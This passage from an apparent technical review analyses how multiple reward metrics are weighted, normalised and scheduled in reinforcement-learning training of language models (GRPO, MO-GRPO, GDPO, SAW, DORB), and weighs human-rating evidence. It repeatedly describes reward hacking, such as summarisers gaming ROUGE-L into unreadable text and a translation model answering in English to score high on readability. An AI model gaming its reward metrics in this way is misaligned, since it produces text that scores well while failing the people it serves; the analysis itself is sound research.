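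*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two equally weighted rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The standard deviation of their sum is $\sqrt{1 + 25} \approx 5.10$, so the rewards' correlations with the advantage are 1/5.10 ≈ 0.196 and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.981. An output that is one standard deviation better on the first reward but a quarter of a standard deviation worse on the second gains 1 and loses 1.25, so its total is lower. Weighting the first reward five times as heavily as the second makes both correlations 0.707.

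Real metrics are often correlated. Theorem 1 of Ichihara and colleagues covers this case for an unweighted sum, and adding the weights gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(m_i, A) = \frac{w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(m_i, m_j)}{\sigma\, \sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma$ now includes the covariances as well. The result is exact only for very large groups, since a group of eight outputs gives noisy estimates of every quantity in it. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change the correlations within a group. The table continues the example, with standard deviations of 1 and 5.

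| Correlation between the two rewards | Equal weights: narrow reward and advantage | Equal weights: wide reward and advantage | Weights 5 to 1: either reward and advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.327 | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.981 | 0.707 |
| 0.5 | 0.629 | 0.988 | 0.866 |

In the top row, equal weights cause the narrow reward's average to fall during training, even though its weight is positive, because outputs that score well on it tend to have a negative advantage. Something similar may have happened when Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. When they added BLEURT and a readability score together, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Within each type of text, the standard deviation of this model's readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its BLEURT scores. For Chinese, with a different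 readability score, the ratio was about 11 for social media posts and 24 for speech. These standard deviations are taken across translations of different texts, so they only approximate the spread among outputs for one input.

*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, likewise warns that a high-variance reward can dominate others that have substantial weights.

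Even when every reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, their relative influence can change during training, because each reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. Suppose a format reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.5 when half the outputs are valid and about 0.1 when 99% are. If an accuracy reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 throughout, weights of 4 for accuracy and 0.5 for format give accuracy 1.6 times the influence of format at first and about 8 times later. Once every output is valid, the format reward has no influence, whatever its weight.

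A designer can separate scale from importance by dividing each reward by its standard deviation before choosing weights. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning from existing models, converts the scores from a set of reward models to z-scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then combines them with weights such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.85 and 0.15. These weights are easier to interpret as importance, although each reward's influence still depends on its correlation with the others.

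Ichihara and colleagues similarly tried fixing the scale in advance, using means and standard deviations from older translation data. This also prevented readability from improving at the expense of BLEURT. But the spread of scores differs between news, literature and speech, so a correction measured on one kind of text may be wrong for another. Methods such as *GDPO* (2026) and the one in *What to Edit Next* (2026) therefore recalculate the scale for each group of outputs. The designer must still decide how much each goal matters. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights after rescaling can be wrong when one goal matters more or one reward model is less reliable.

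### The cost of searching

Trying 100 values for each of $n$ weights takes $100^n$ training runs, which is a million for three rewards. In *DORB*, Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020) present a method that switches between metrics during training. They say they did not compare it with a fixed weighted sum because tuning the weights would take too many runs, so their experiments cannot show whether a well-chosen fixed sum would have done as well.

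Under GRPO, only the ratios between the weights matter. Multiplying every weight by ten changes nothing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the factor. One weight can therefore stay at 1. With three rewards, trying five values for each of the other two weights takes 25 runs instead of 125. Without the division, the overall size of the weights matters too, because larger rewards make a given KL penalty relatively weaker.

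Even 25 runs are expensive with a large model, and published searches are often smaller. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) compares two sets of weights that include all four of its rewards. One gives 0.1 to format and 0.3 to each of the other rewards, while the other gives 0.4 to accuracy and 0.2 to each of the rest. All four weights differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

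### What the search should maximise

If researchers choose the weights that give the highest CIDEr score, the search will tend to put more weight on CIDEr. In the captioning experiment by Rennie and colleagues, each metric was highest when it was the only reward. The search could therefore remove the protection the other metrics were meant to provide, and researchers would be gaming CIDEr through their choice of weights. Choosing weights to maximise the weighted sum itself makes no sense, because each set of weights defines a different sum and doubling them all doubles the result.

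Choosing weights on a metric that is not rewarded avoids this, but the answer then depends on the metric. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) tried several weights for BLEU alongside a reward model and reports three evaluation scores:

| Reward | CEA100 | CEA5 | CRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 64.48 | 3.50 | 69.71 |
| Reward model plus 0.01 × BLEU | 66.10 | 3.58 | 71.86 |
| Reward model plus 0.05 × BLEU | 67.25 | 3.60 | 73.11 |
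| Reward model plus 0.1 × BLEU | 66.80 | 3.59 | 73.40 |
| BLEU alone | 65.49 | 3.53 | 72.75 |

A BLEU weight of 0.05 gives the best CEA5 and CEA100, but CRF is highest at 0.1. The paper's conclusion that 0.05 is best and that higher weights do harm therefore holds for only two of the three scores. The differences between these two weights are small compared with the gain from adding BLEU at all. BLEU alone beats the reward model alone on all three scores.

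The cartoon study had a similar conflict. Giving accuracy more weight raised one ranking score by 4.68 points but lowered matching accuracy by 1.33. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the largest improvement in COMET came from a reward based on Node-chrF, not from training on BLEU. Repeatedly using a metric to choose weights also makes that metric less reliable as evidence, because the winning weights may be ahead partly by chance or because of a flaw in the metric.

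Human ratings are a better target but take far more work. To compare seven systems on 50 articles, Scialom and colleagues had three people rate each summary, for a total of 1,050 ratings. Comparing 25 sets of weights in the same way would take 3,750. Fitting weights to existing ratings needs no extra training runs, but the fit may miss faults that appear only after training. The model trained with equal weights and the one trained with the fitted weights scored almost the same on their fitted metric (136.43 and 136.40), although people rated the first much less readable (5.94 against 6.96).

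Ratings also don't establish how much each quality matters. Zhang and Lapata compared their final system with an older phrase-based one on Newsela. People rated the new system higher for fluency (3.71 against 3.56) and simplicity (3.04 against 2.09), but lower for preserving meaning (3.07 against 3.58). The new system has the higher unweighted average, but someone who gives meaning more than about 2.2 times the weight of each other quality would choose the older one.

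## Alternating, adaptive and normalised rewards

Alternating between metrics is the simplest way to avoid a weighted sum. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained a news summariser on two rewards, switching from one to the other with each mini-batch (the set of examples used for a single update). Each update used the self-critical method, which compares a sampled summary with the greedy one. One reward was a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight. The other was an entailment score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reference summary implies what the generated sentences say.

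Pasunuru and Bansal alternated rewards to avoid finding the right scale and weight for each, but the problem largely remains. Single updates are small, so one update on each reward has almost the same effect as one update on their sum. If the sampled and greedy summaries typically differ by 0.05 in ROUGE and by 0.30 in entailment score, the entailment updates will be about six times as large as the ROUGE updates, and entailment would dominate an equally weighted sum by the same ratio. Training on ROUGE more often would correct this, but the number of updates each reward gets then acts as a weight. The method also keeps the supervised loss, whose share someone still has to set by hand.

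Alternation doesn't remove flaws from the rewards either. Very short sentences can get misleadingly high entailment scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the score by the ratio of the generated summary's length to the reference's. Their formula doesn't cap this ratio, so a summary 50% longer than the reference gets a 50% higher reward for the same entailment probability. The ROUGE reward probably discourages such padding, because extra words lower precision, but it would also do so in a weighted sum.

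### Letting results decide which metric comes next

DORB, from Pasunuru and colleagues, also trains on one metric at a time but uses earlier results to choose which one. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown payouts. The player has to balance pulling the arms that have paid well against trying the others. In DORB, each metric is an arm, and pulling it means training on that metric for a fixed number of mini-batches. The program then scores the model on validation data to determine the payout.

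The metrics have different ranges, so the program first rescales each validation score $R$ by comparing it with recent scores on the same metric. If $q_{20}$ and $q_{80}$ are the 20th and 80th percentiles of those scores, the rescaled score is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - q_{20}}{q_{80} - q_{20}}$$

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. For example, if the two percentiles for ROUGE-L are 46.2 and 46.8, a score of 46.5 becomes 0.5, and any score above 46.8 becomes 1.

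The choice follows an algorithm called Exp3, which gives each of the $K$ metrics a weight $w_i$ and picks metric $i$ with probability

$$p_i = (1 - \gamma)\, \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

The program makes a share $\gamma$ of its choices completely at random, so that no metric drops out for good. After each round, it multiplies the weight of the metric it just used by $\exp(\gamma \hat{R} / (K p_i))$, where $\hat{R}$ is now the payout. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that the program tries an unlikely metric less often. With three equally weighted metrics, $\gamma = 0.1$ and a payout of 0.8, the weight grows by a factor of about 1.08, and the metric's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.350.

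Pasunuru and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding bandits. In the first, a single bandit's reward is the average of the rescaled validation scores on all the metrics. The second is hierarchical, with a separate bandit for each metric. At regular intervals, a controller switches to the bandit for the metric with the lowest rescaled score, and that bandit's reward is its own metric's score alone.

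The hierarchical bandit can still train on any of the metrics, because the best way to raise one score may be to train on another. This seems to have happened when the team trained a question-writing model with ROUGE-L, a paraphrase score and a question-answering score as rewards. The controller mostly picked ROUGE-L as the weakest metric, but the bandit for ROUGE-L did not favour training on ROUGE-L.

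The rescaling affects only the bandit's rewards. The updates to the text generator still use the raw metrics, so a metric with a wide spread has a larger effect each time it is selected. The cap at 1 also limits what the bandit can learn. While the model is improving steadily, nearly every new validation score exceeds the 80th percentile of recent ones, so the bandit gets about the same reward for every metric.

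DORB also has its own settings, which the team tuned by hand on validation data. They used $\gamma = 0.1$ and rounds of 100 mini-batches for generating questions, and $\gamma = 0.15$ and rounds of 10 for turning database facts into text. For questions, choosing the metric at random gave nearly the same automatic scores as strict alternation, and the bandits scored slightly higher than both.

Like a search for fixed weights, the bandit's choice of reward depends on the quality of the scores that guide it. DORB evaluates those choices with the same metrics it uses as training rewards, so if the model learns to game ROUGE-L, the higher validation score counts as success for the bandit.

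### Giving every metric the same spread

MO-GRPO, from Ichihara and colleagues, trains on all the rewards at once but puts them on a common scale first. Where GRPO normalises the total, MO-GRPO normalises each reward $r_k$ separately within the group and then adds the results, so the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

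This is a weighted sum in which each metric's weight is one divided by its standard deviation, recalculated for every input. A metric's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation, so $K$ uncorrelated rewards all have the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.5 for four. The units of each metric also do not affect the result.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested this in a simulation without text. A policy chose among 50 actions, each with a hidden value, and received three noisy measurements of that value as rewards. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 in the first reward, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third, and a tenth of the first reward was also subtracted from the second. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

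This clearly demonstrates the problem with GRPO, but it does not show that equal influence is ideal. The first and third rewards have the same average for every action, but the third is far less noisy, so a designer who knew this would rely on the third almost entirely. MO-GRPO gives it no more influence than the first.

Weighting normalised rewards equally can also give them unequal influence when metrics overlap. Suppose the rewards are BLEU, ROUGE and an accuracy score, where BLEU and ROUGE have a correlation of 0.8 and accuracy is uncorrelated with both. The variance of the normalised sum is then 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, so the correlation with the advantage is $1.8/\sqrt{4.6} \approx 0.84$ for BLEU and ROUGE, but only $1/\sqrt{4.6} \approx 0.47$ for accuracy. Including two similar metrics has unintentionally given word overlap more influence than accuracy.

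Normalisation also leaves the metric unchanged. In one of the translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO answered in English instead of Japanese, and an English sentence scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. MO-GRPO avoided this by reducing the influence of readability, but English text would still get a nearly perfect score on the metric.

### Telling one success from two

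*GDPO*, which researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA published in January 2026, uses the same normalisation to solve a different problem. GRPO can give the same advantages to groups of outputs that differ in an important way. Suppose a model writes two outputs, and each can earn one point on each of two tests. If the first output fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation (which divides by one less than the number of outputs) is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71.

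If the second output passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, so GRPO reinforces an output that passes both tests no more strongly than one that passes only one.

GDPO calculates advantages separately for each test. When the second output passes only one test, that test contributes −0.71 to the first output's advantage and 0.71 to the second's, and the test that both outputs fail contributes nothing. When the second output passes both tests, each test contributes these same amounts, so the sums are −1.41 and 1.41.

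A further step subtracts the batch mean from these sums and divides them by their standard deviation across the whole batch of many inputs. The mean is already zero because the advantages in every group add up to zero, so the step only rescales the sums and keeps the two-to-one ratio between the cases. It stops the updates from growing as designers add rewards, since a sum of $K$ uncorrelated normalised rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

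*GDPO* also claims to distinguish outputs with equal totals, and gives an example with three outputs. The first two pass only the first test, and the third passes only the second. With equal weights, however, GDPO's sums are zero too, because each output passes exactly one of the two tests, which makes its advantages on them equal and opposite.

The experiments covered tool use, mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, so they do not measure prose quality. In the tool-use task, models learned to call software functions and received a reward from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the call and 0 or 1 for format. In mathematics, they earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives some results as percentages. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

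| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool use: accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool use: correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool use: accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool use: correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME: accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME: answers over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
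| Qwen3-4B, AIME: accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME: answers over the limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one, so its lead in accuracy is less consistent than the paper suggests. On AIME, all three models were less accurate after training with either method, probably because hard problems need long answers.

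For code, the team also tried three rewards: the share of tests passed, length, and whether the program ran without errors. On four benchmarks, models trained with GDPO passed about the same share of tests as those trained with GRPO, but had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on all four.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same tool-use task with a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored higher than the other method with the smaller model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower with the larger one (35.6% against 36.3%). GDPO's gains on this task may therefore depend on details of the training run or the evaluation.

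A simpler remedy would be to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, since totals of 0 and 1 then give smaller advantages than totals of 0 and 2. When *GDPO* tested this on tool use with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of the outputs had the correct format. A likely reason is that format was worth only one point, while the reward for a correct call could vary by six points. Without the division, groups that differ only in format produce much smaller updates than groups that differ in correctness.

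### Rewarding the easy goal only after the hard one

Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving a difficult problem. In the mathematics experiments, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 updates under both methods, and its accuracy fell at first. *GDPO* reports an attempt to prevent this in a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, by reducing the weight on length. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

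Problems that the model cannot yet solve may explain why the weight on length had so little effect. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. Under GDPO, a smaller weight weakens the push towards short answers, but no accuracy signal opposes that push on these problems.

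The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. More generally, a conditioned reward pays for an easy goal $r_{\text{easy}}$ only if the score on a harder one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With equal weights and without the condition, a short wrong answer earns one point, the same as a long correct one. With the condition, wrong answers earn nothing, whatever their length, so a group of wrong answers no longer pushes the model towards brevity. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME.

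| Training | Accuracy (%) | Answers over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The condition improved accuracy on AIME under both methods, and with GDPO the model became more accurate than it had been before training. However, the condition also increased the share of overlong answers. On the other four benchmarks the effect on accuracy was smaller, and under GRPO accuracy fell on three of them. The condition also made the effect of the weights more predictable, and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily raised the share of overlong answers.

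A program can check a mathematical answer with near certainty, but text generation rarely has a condition this reliable. Suppose a designer rewards readability only when ROUGE-L is at least 0.8. The sentence that wrongly says the council "opened" the old bridge would earn the readability reward because it scores 0.875, but the accurate paraphrase would not, because it scores 0.67. The condition would then make the flaw in ROUGE more harmful, because a text with too low a ROUGE-L score would lose the readability reward as well.

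### Weights that change during training

Normalising each reward separately can inflate meaningless differences in any of them, as GRPO's division does for a single reward. He and colleagues illustrate this with four outputs and two rewards. The model has almost mastered the first reward. One output scores 0.05 below average on it, another scores 0.05 above, and the other two are average. Only the output that scored slightly low on the first reward does well on the second.

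Normalisation turns the differences of 0.05 into advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. On the second reward, the good output gets 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The good output's total is therefore 0.32, which is lower than the 0.84 for the output that was 0.05 above average on the first reward. GRPO ranks these two outputs correctly, but He and colleagues give another example in which it fails because the real differences on the second reward are as small as the noise on the first.

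Their method, SAW, gives less weight to rewards that barely vary. It divides each reward's standard deviation across the batch by its mean, which gives the coefficient of variation $c_k = \sigma_k / \mu_k$, and sets the weight to

$$w_k = \frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}$$

These weights multiply the raw rewards in GRPO and the normalised rewards in GDPO. In the tool-use task, the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 updates, before the model had improved much on format. SAW then shifted weight to the format reward, and the format score rose sooner than under plain GRPO.

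The method assumes that the model has little left to learn from a reward that varies little, but a rare failure can be the most serious kind. Suppose that 98% of summaries pass a factual check and 10% pass a style test. The coefficients of variation are 0.14 and 3.0, so the factual check gets less than 5% of the weight. Under GRPO, the check's smaller spread reduces its influence further, so the style test has about 45 times as much influence on the update. The weight on the check will rise again only after factual errors become more common.

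The weights also depend on where a scale starts. If half the outputs pass a test, scoring failures as 0 and passes as 1 gives a coefficient of variation of 1, while scoring them as 1 and 2 gives 0.33. This problem, which He et al. acknowledge, affects rewards that can be negative, because the method has to shift them first.

Adding SAW raised tool-use accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and method. In a second experiment, on Reddit post summaries, a Gemini model scored quality and conciseness, each out of 10. SAW raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 under GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 under GDPO. But the same Gemini model had supplied the training rewards using the same instructions, so this experiment could not detect gaming of its scores.

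*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for changing the weights. Suppose a model can reach scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) on two metrics. The last is a reasonable compromise, but no fixed weights would select it. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted score is always 0.4, while one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5.

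The argument is weaker for a model that can mix its outputs. If the model writes each extreme half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the compromise on both metrics. Readers might still prefer summaries that are all fairly clear and fairly accurate to a mixture in which some are clear but false and the rest are accurate but unreadable. Average metric scores don't capture that preference. Changing the weights also does not guarantee that training will reach the compromise.

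Their more flexible method adjusts the weights by comparing gradients. If $g_k$ is the gradient for reward $k$, the program multiplies the weight of reward $i$ by

$$\exp\big(\tau\, g_i \cdot (g_1 + \dots + g_K)\big)$$

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1, with $\tau$ controlling how fast they change. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others. Lu and colleagues used this to train a model on the accuracy, conciseness and clarity of mathematical answers. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, because the model learned to be concise quickly, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

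The same rule could be harmful when text metrics overlap. Suppose BLEU and ROUGE have identical gradients of length 1 and the gradient for accuracy, also of length 1, is perpendicular to them. The products in the exponent are then 2 for BLEU, 2 for ROUGE and 1 for accuracy. If the gradients stay like this until the values of $\tau$ add up to 1, equal starting weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. An easily gamed metric could also gain weight, since a quick route to a higher score produces a large gradient.

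The reported gains are hard to interpret because a fixed-weight run matched them under different training settings. With GRPO, the gradient method reached 83.6% accuracy with answers averaging 650 tokens, while fixed weights in the same experiment gave similar accuracy with 831 to 861 tokens. But in another experiment in the paper, which used a constant learning rate, one set of fixed weights reached 83.7% with 650 tokens. Lu and colleagues also found only limited gains in two other models, which lost accuracy whenever their answers became shorter. The gradient method also slows training. When He and colleagues tested it with two rewards, each training step took about 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, while SAW added less than 3%.

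A second method from Lu and colleagues keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model achieves a combination of scores that earlier versions did not match. All the outputs in a batch share this factor, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. Unless the team left out that division, the factor cannot explain any differences in their GRPO runs.

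Training can also adjust the reward weights to meet explicit targets. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system in Alibaba's Qwen App that suggests further edits after a user generates or changes an image. Its training combines five rewards, based on users' clicks, valid format, wording close to that of the supervised model, length and variety. After each batch, the weights on length and variety rise if the suggestions miss the target and fall if they meet it. The designers capped these weights because too much pressure for variety can make the model invent unrelated objects.

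The team added the parts of this method in stages. Training on clicks and all the other rewards except variety increased the share of redundant suggestions from 17.2% to 28.1%. Adding a reward for variety lowered it to 19.1%, and then normalising each reward and adapting the weights lowered it to 11.9%. The experiment does not separate the effects of these last two changes.

Reweighting was much less effective at reducing suggestions that did not fit the image, such as removing a hat that nobody was wearing. These made up 3.0% of suggestions before reinforcement learning and 4.0% after the team added the reward for variety. Normalisation and adaptive weights reduced the share only to 3.7%, because none of the five rewards directly checked whether an edit was possible. The share fell to 0.9% when the team added a reward from a separate model that inspected the image.

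## One reward against several, rated by people

To show that using several rewards reduces gaming, a study needs human ratings of the same model before reinforcement learning, after training on one metric, and after training on several. The first two ratings show whether the model gamed the single metric, and the third shows whether the extra metrics helped. Most studies left out at least one of these ratings, so they show only that people liked the text from a model trained with several rewards.

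### A summariser with all three ratings

Scialom and colleagues ran all three versions on the same 50 news articles and had three English speakers score every summary for readability and relevance. The combined reward consisted of ROUGE-L and two scores from a question-answering program, with either equal weights or weights fitted to earlier human ratings.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Matching answers | Probability of correct answer | Readability | Relevance |
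|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three rewards, equal weights | 38.33 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three rewards, fitted weights | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone is a clear case of gaming. ROUGE-L rose by 4.2 points while readability fell by nearly five points on a ten-point scale. The summaries often started sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. Both question-answering scores, which were not part of this reward, also fell, as did ROUGE-2, from 17.78 to 16.30. The held-out metrics therefore correctly showed a decline in quality, but a drop from 40 to 38 gives little idea of how unreadable the summaries had become.

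With fitted weights, readability was statistically indistinguishable from the supervised model's, and relevance was 0.39 higher. The human reference summaries scored 7.40 for relevance, so the gain closed about a quarter of the gap between the supervised model and the references. Equal weights raised relevance slightly more, but readability was still 1.13 below the supervised model's.

This is the most direct human evidence for joint rewards, but it has a serious confound. The combined models raised ROUGE-L by only 0.5 and 0.9 points, so they may have done less damage because they optimised ROUGE-L less. The model with equal weights lost about 1.3 points of readability for each point of ROUGE-L it gained, compared with about 1.2 for the model trained on ROUGE-L alone. Readability need not fall in proportion to the ROUGE-L gain, but these figures give no sign that the extra metrics made a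 given gain less harmful. The model with fitted weights lost only about 0.2 points per point gained, but that figure rests on a very small change in readability.

The weight on the supervised loss may also have differed between the models. Scialom and colleagues used a mixing factor of 0.5 for the combined models but do not state the factor for the ROUGE-only model. In the earlier experiment by Paulus and colleagues, adding supervised loss to a ROUGE-L reward was enough to restore readability without a second metric. That model's relevance rating was also 0.31 above the supervised model's, nearly the same gain as Scialom and colleagues got with the fitted weights.

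A cleaner test would give both models the same mixing factor, have people rate several saved versions of each, and compare versions with equal ROUGE-L scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) similarly follows a model through training, but uses benchmarks instead of human ratings. It counts a falling benchmark score as reward hacking if the reward is still rising.

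Scialom and colleagues did not train a model on the question-answering scores alone, either, so the gain in relevance may come from using better metrics, and combining them with ROUGE-L may have added nothing. The choice of training articles mattered at least as much. In some runs, half the training articles came without reference summaries, so only the question-answering scores could reward the model on them. Relevance hardly changed when these were social media posts (6.26). It rose to 6.75 with news articles from the same collection, and to 6.80 with the test articles themselves, including those used in the human evaluation.

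### Captions with an obvious fault

Two captioning studies first used a single metric as the reward, and its failure was obvious without any ratings. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained a model only on SPICE, which largely ignores grammar, it wrote long, repetitive sentences. Its caption for a photo of a fire engine included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". They dropped this model, and after they added CIDEr to the reward, the repetition disappeared from their examples.

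People then rated three models' captions of 492 images. One model had only supervised training, one was trained with SPICE plus CIDEr as the reward, and one with a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Three raters judged each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority rating was used. The supervised model's captions were rated at least okay 38% of the time. Both models trained on combined rewards did significantly better, and SPICE plus CIDEr beat the larger sum by four percentage points (p = 0.014). All three models were far below human captions, 87% of which were rated at least okay in a separate check.

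Training on the larger sum of metrics gave higher scores than training on SPICE plus CIDEr on all the standard captioning metrics, but people liked the resulting captions less. This fits the theory that adding metrics with similar flaws helps little. SPICE differs more from CIDEr than BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE do, because it compares objects and relations instead of word sequences.

The ratings don't show whether adding SPICE to CIDEr improved on CIDEr alone, because people did not rate the model the team had trained only on CIDEr. That model scored 0.995 on CIDEr and 0.333 on BLEU-4, close to the 1.000 and 0.322 of the model trained on both. CIDEr scores are much larger than SPICE scores, so the equally weighted sum may have acted much like CIDEr alone. The ratings don't fully support the paper's claim that people prefer the combined model's captions to those from "any of the other metrics".

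*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) starts with CLIP's score as the reward, which needs no reference captions. CLIP is a neural network, trained on images and text from the web, that scores how well a text matches an image. Training on this score alone produced very distinctive captions. A retrieval program found the right image from the caption 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human captions. But the program was itself a version of CLIP, and the captions had become ungrammatical. One caption of an airport ended in "terminal window motion position area motionn".

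To fix this, the researchers took human captions and repeated, removed, inserted or shuffled words in them. They then fine-tuned CLIP's text network to tell the originals from the damaged copies, and added the resulting grammar score to the reward. The captions' CIDEr score rose from 11.2 to 71.0, and the repetition disappeared from the published examples. However, retrieval fell from 42.5% to 35.8%, so the captions became somewhat less distinctive.

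For each of 50 images, ten people then compared the repaired model's caption with those from a supervised model and a model trained on CIDEr. The table shows the repaired model's wins and losses in percent. The rest were ties.

| Criterion | Against supervised model: won / lost | Against CIDEr-trained model: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.0 / 41.8 | 51.0 / 30.8 |
| Background | 52.8 / 35.0 | 53.9 / 25.4 |
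| Objects | 52.0 / 36.6 | 55.2 / 32.8 |
| Attributes | 57.2 / 36.8 | 55.8 / 37.2 |
| Relations | 44.6 / 44.2 | 49.2 / 39.6 |

The paper describes a strong preference on all criteria, but the overall lead over the supervised model is only seven points, and the two were level on relations. The comparison also doesn't test whether the second reward fixed the problems caused by training on CLIP alone, because raters did not see captions from the CLIP-only model and were not asked about grammar. The automatic scores cannot isolate the second reward's effect either, because the fine-tuning also changed the network that calculates the CLIP score.

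The same ratings give an indirect hint that training on CIDEr made captions worse. The repaired model beat the CIDEr-trained captions by 20 points overall and the supervised captions by only seven, although CIDEr training had raised the CIDEr score from 110.3 to 124.9. A direct comparison of the CIDEr-trained and supervised captions might have given a different result, and the ratings cover only 50 images. The rating criteria also favour detailed captions, which training on CIDEr discourages when the references mention only the main objects.

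### Rewards that do little visible damage

Pasunuru and Bansal asked people to compare two systems' summaries of 100 news articles. One system was their own model, trained alternately on weighted ROUGE and entailment rewards, and the other was an earlier supervised summariser by See, Liu and Manning. For relevance, people preferred the two-reward model's summary in 55 cases and the earlier system's in 34. For readability, they preferred the two-reward model's in 54 and the earlier system's in 33. The rest were ties. Leaving out ties, if the systems were equally good, a lead at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time on either measure.

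The earlier system is a reasonable stand-in for the starting model, because Pasunuru and Bansal's own supervised model had nearly the same design and similar ROUGE scores. The ratings therefore suggest that training on both rewards improved the summaries. They can't show that two rewards were better than one, because people did not rate any of the single-reward models. On the automatic metrics, the entailment reward added little to the weighted version of ROUGE:

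| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| Weighted ROUGE | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| Weighted ROUGE and entailment | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

People did not rate the model trained on weighted ROUGE alone, and they might have liked it as much as the two-reward model. The two-reward model had a larger lead over the ROUGE-L model on a separate set of 2002 news articles that none of the models had trained on, with a ROUGE-L score of 35.52 against 32.72. But Pasunuru and Bansal report no human ratings for this set.

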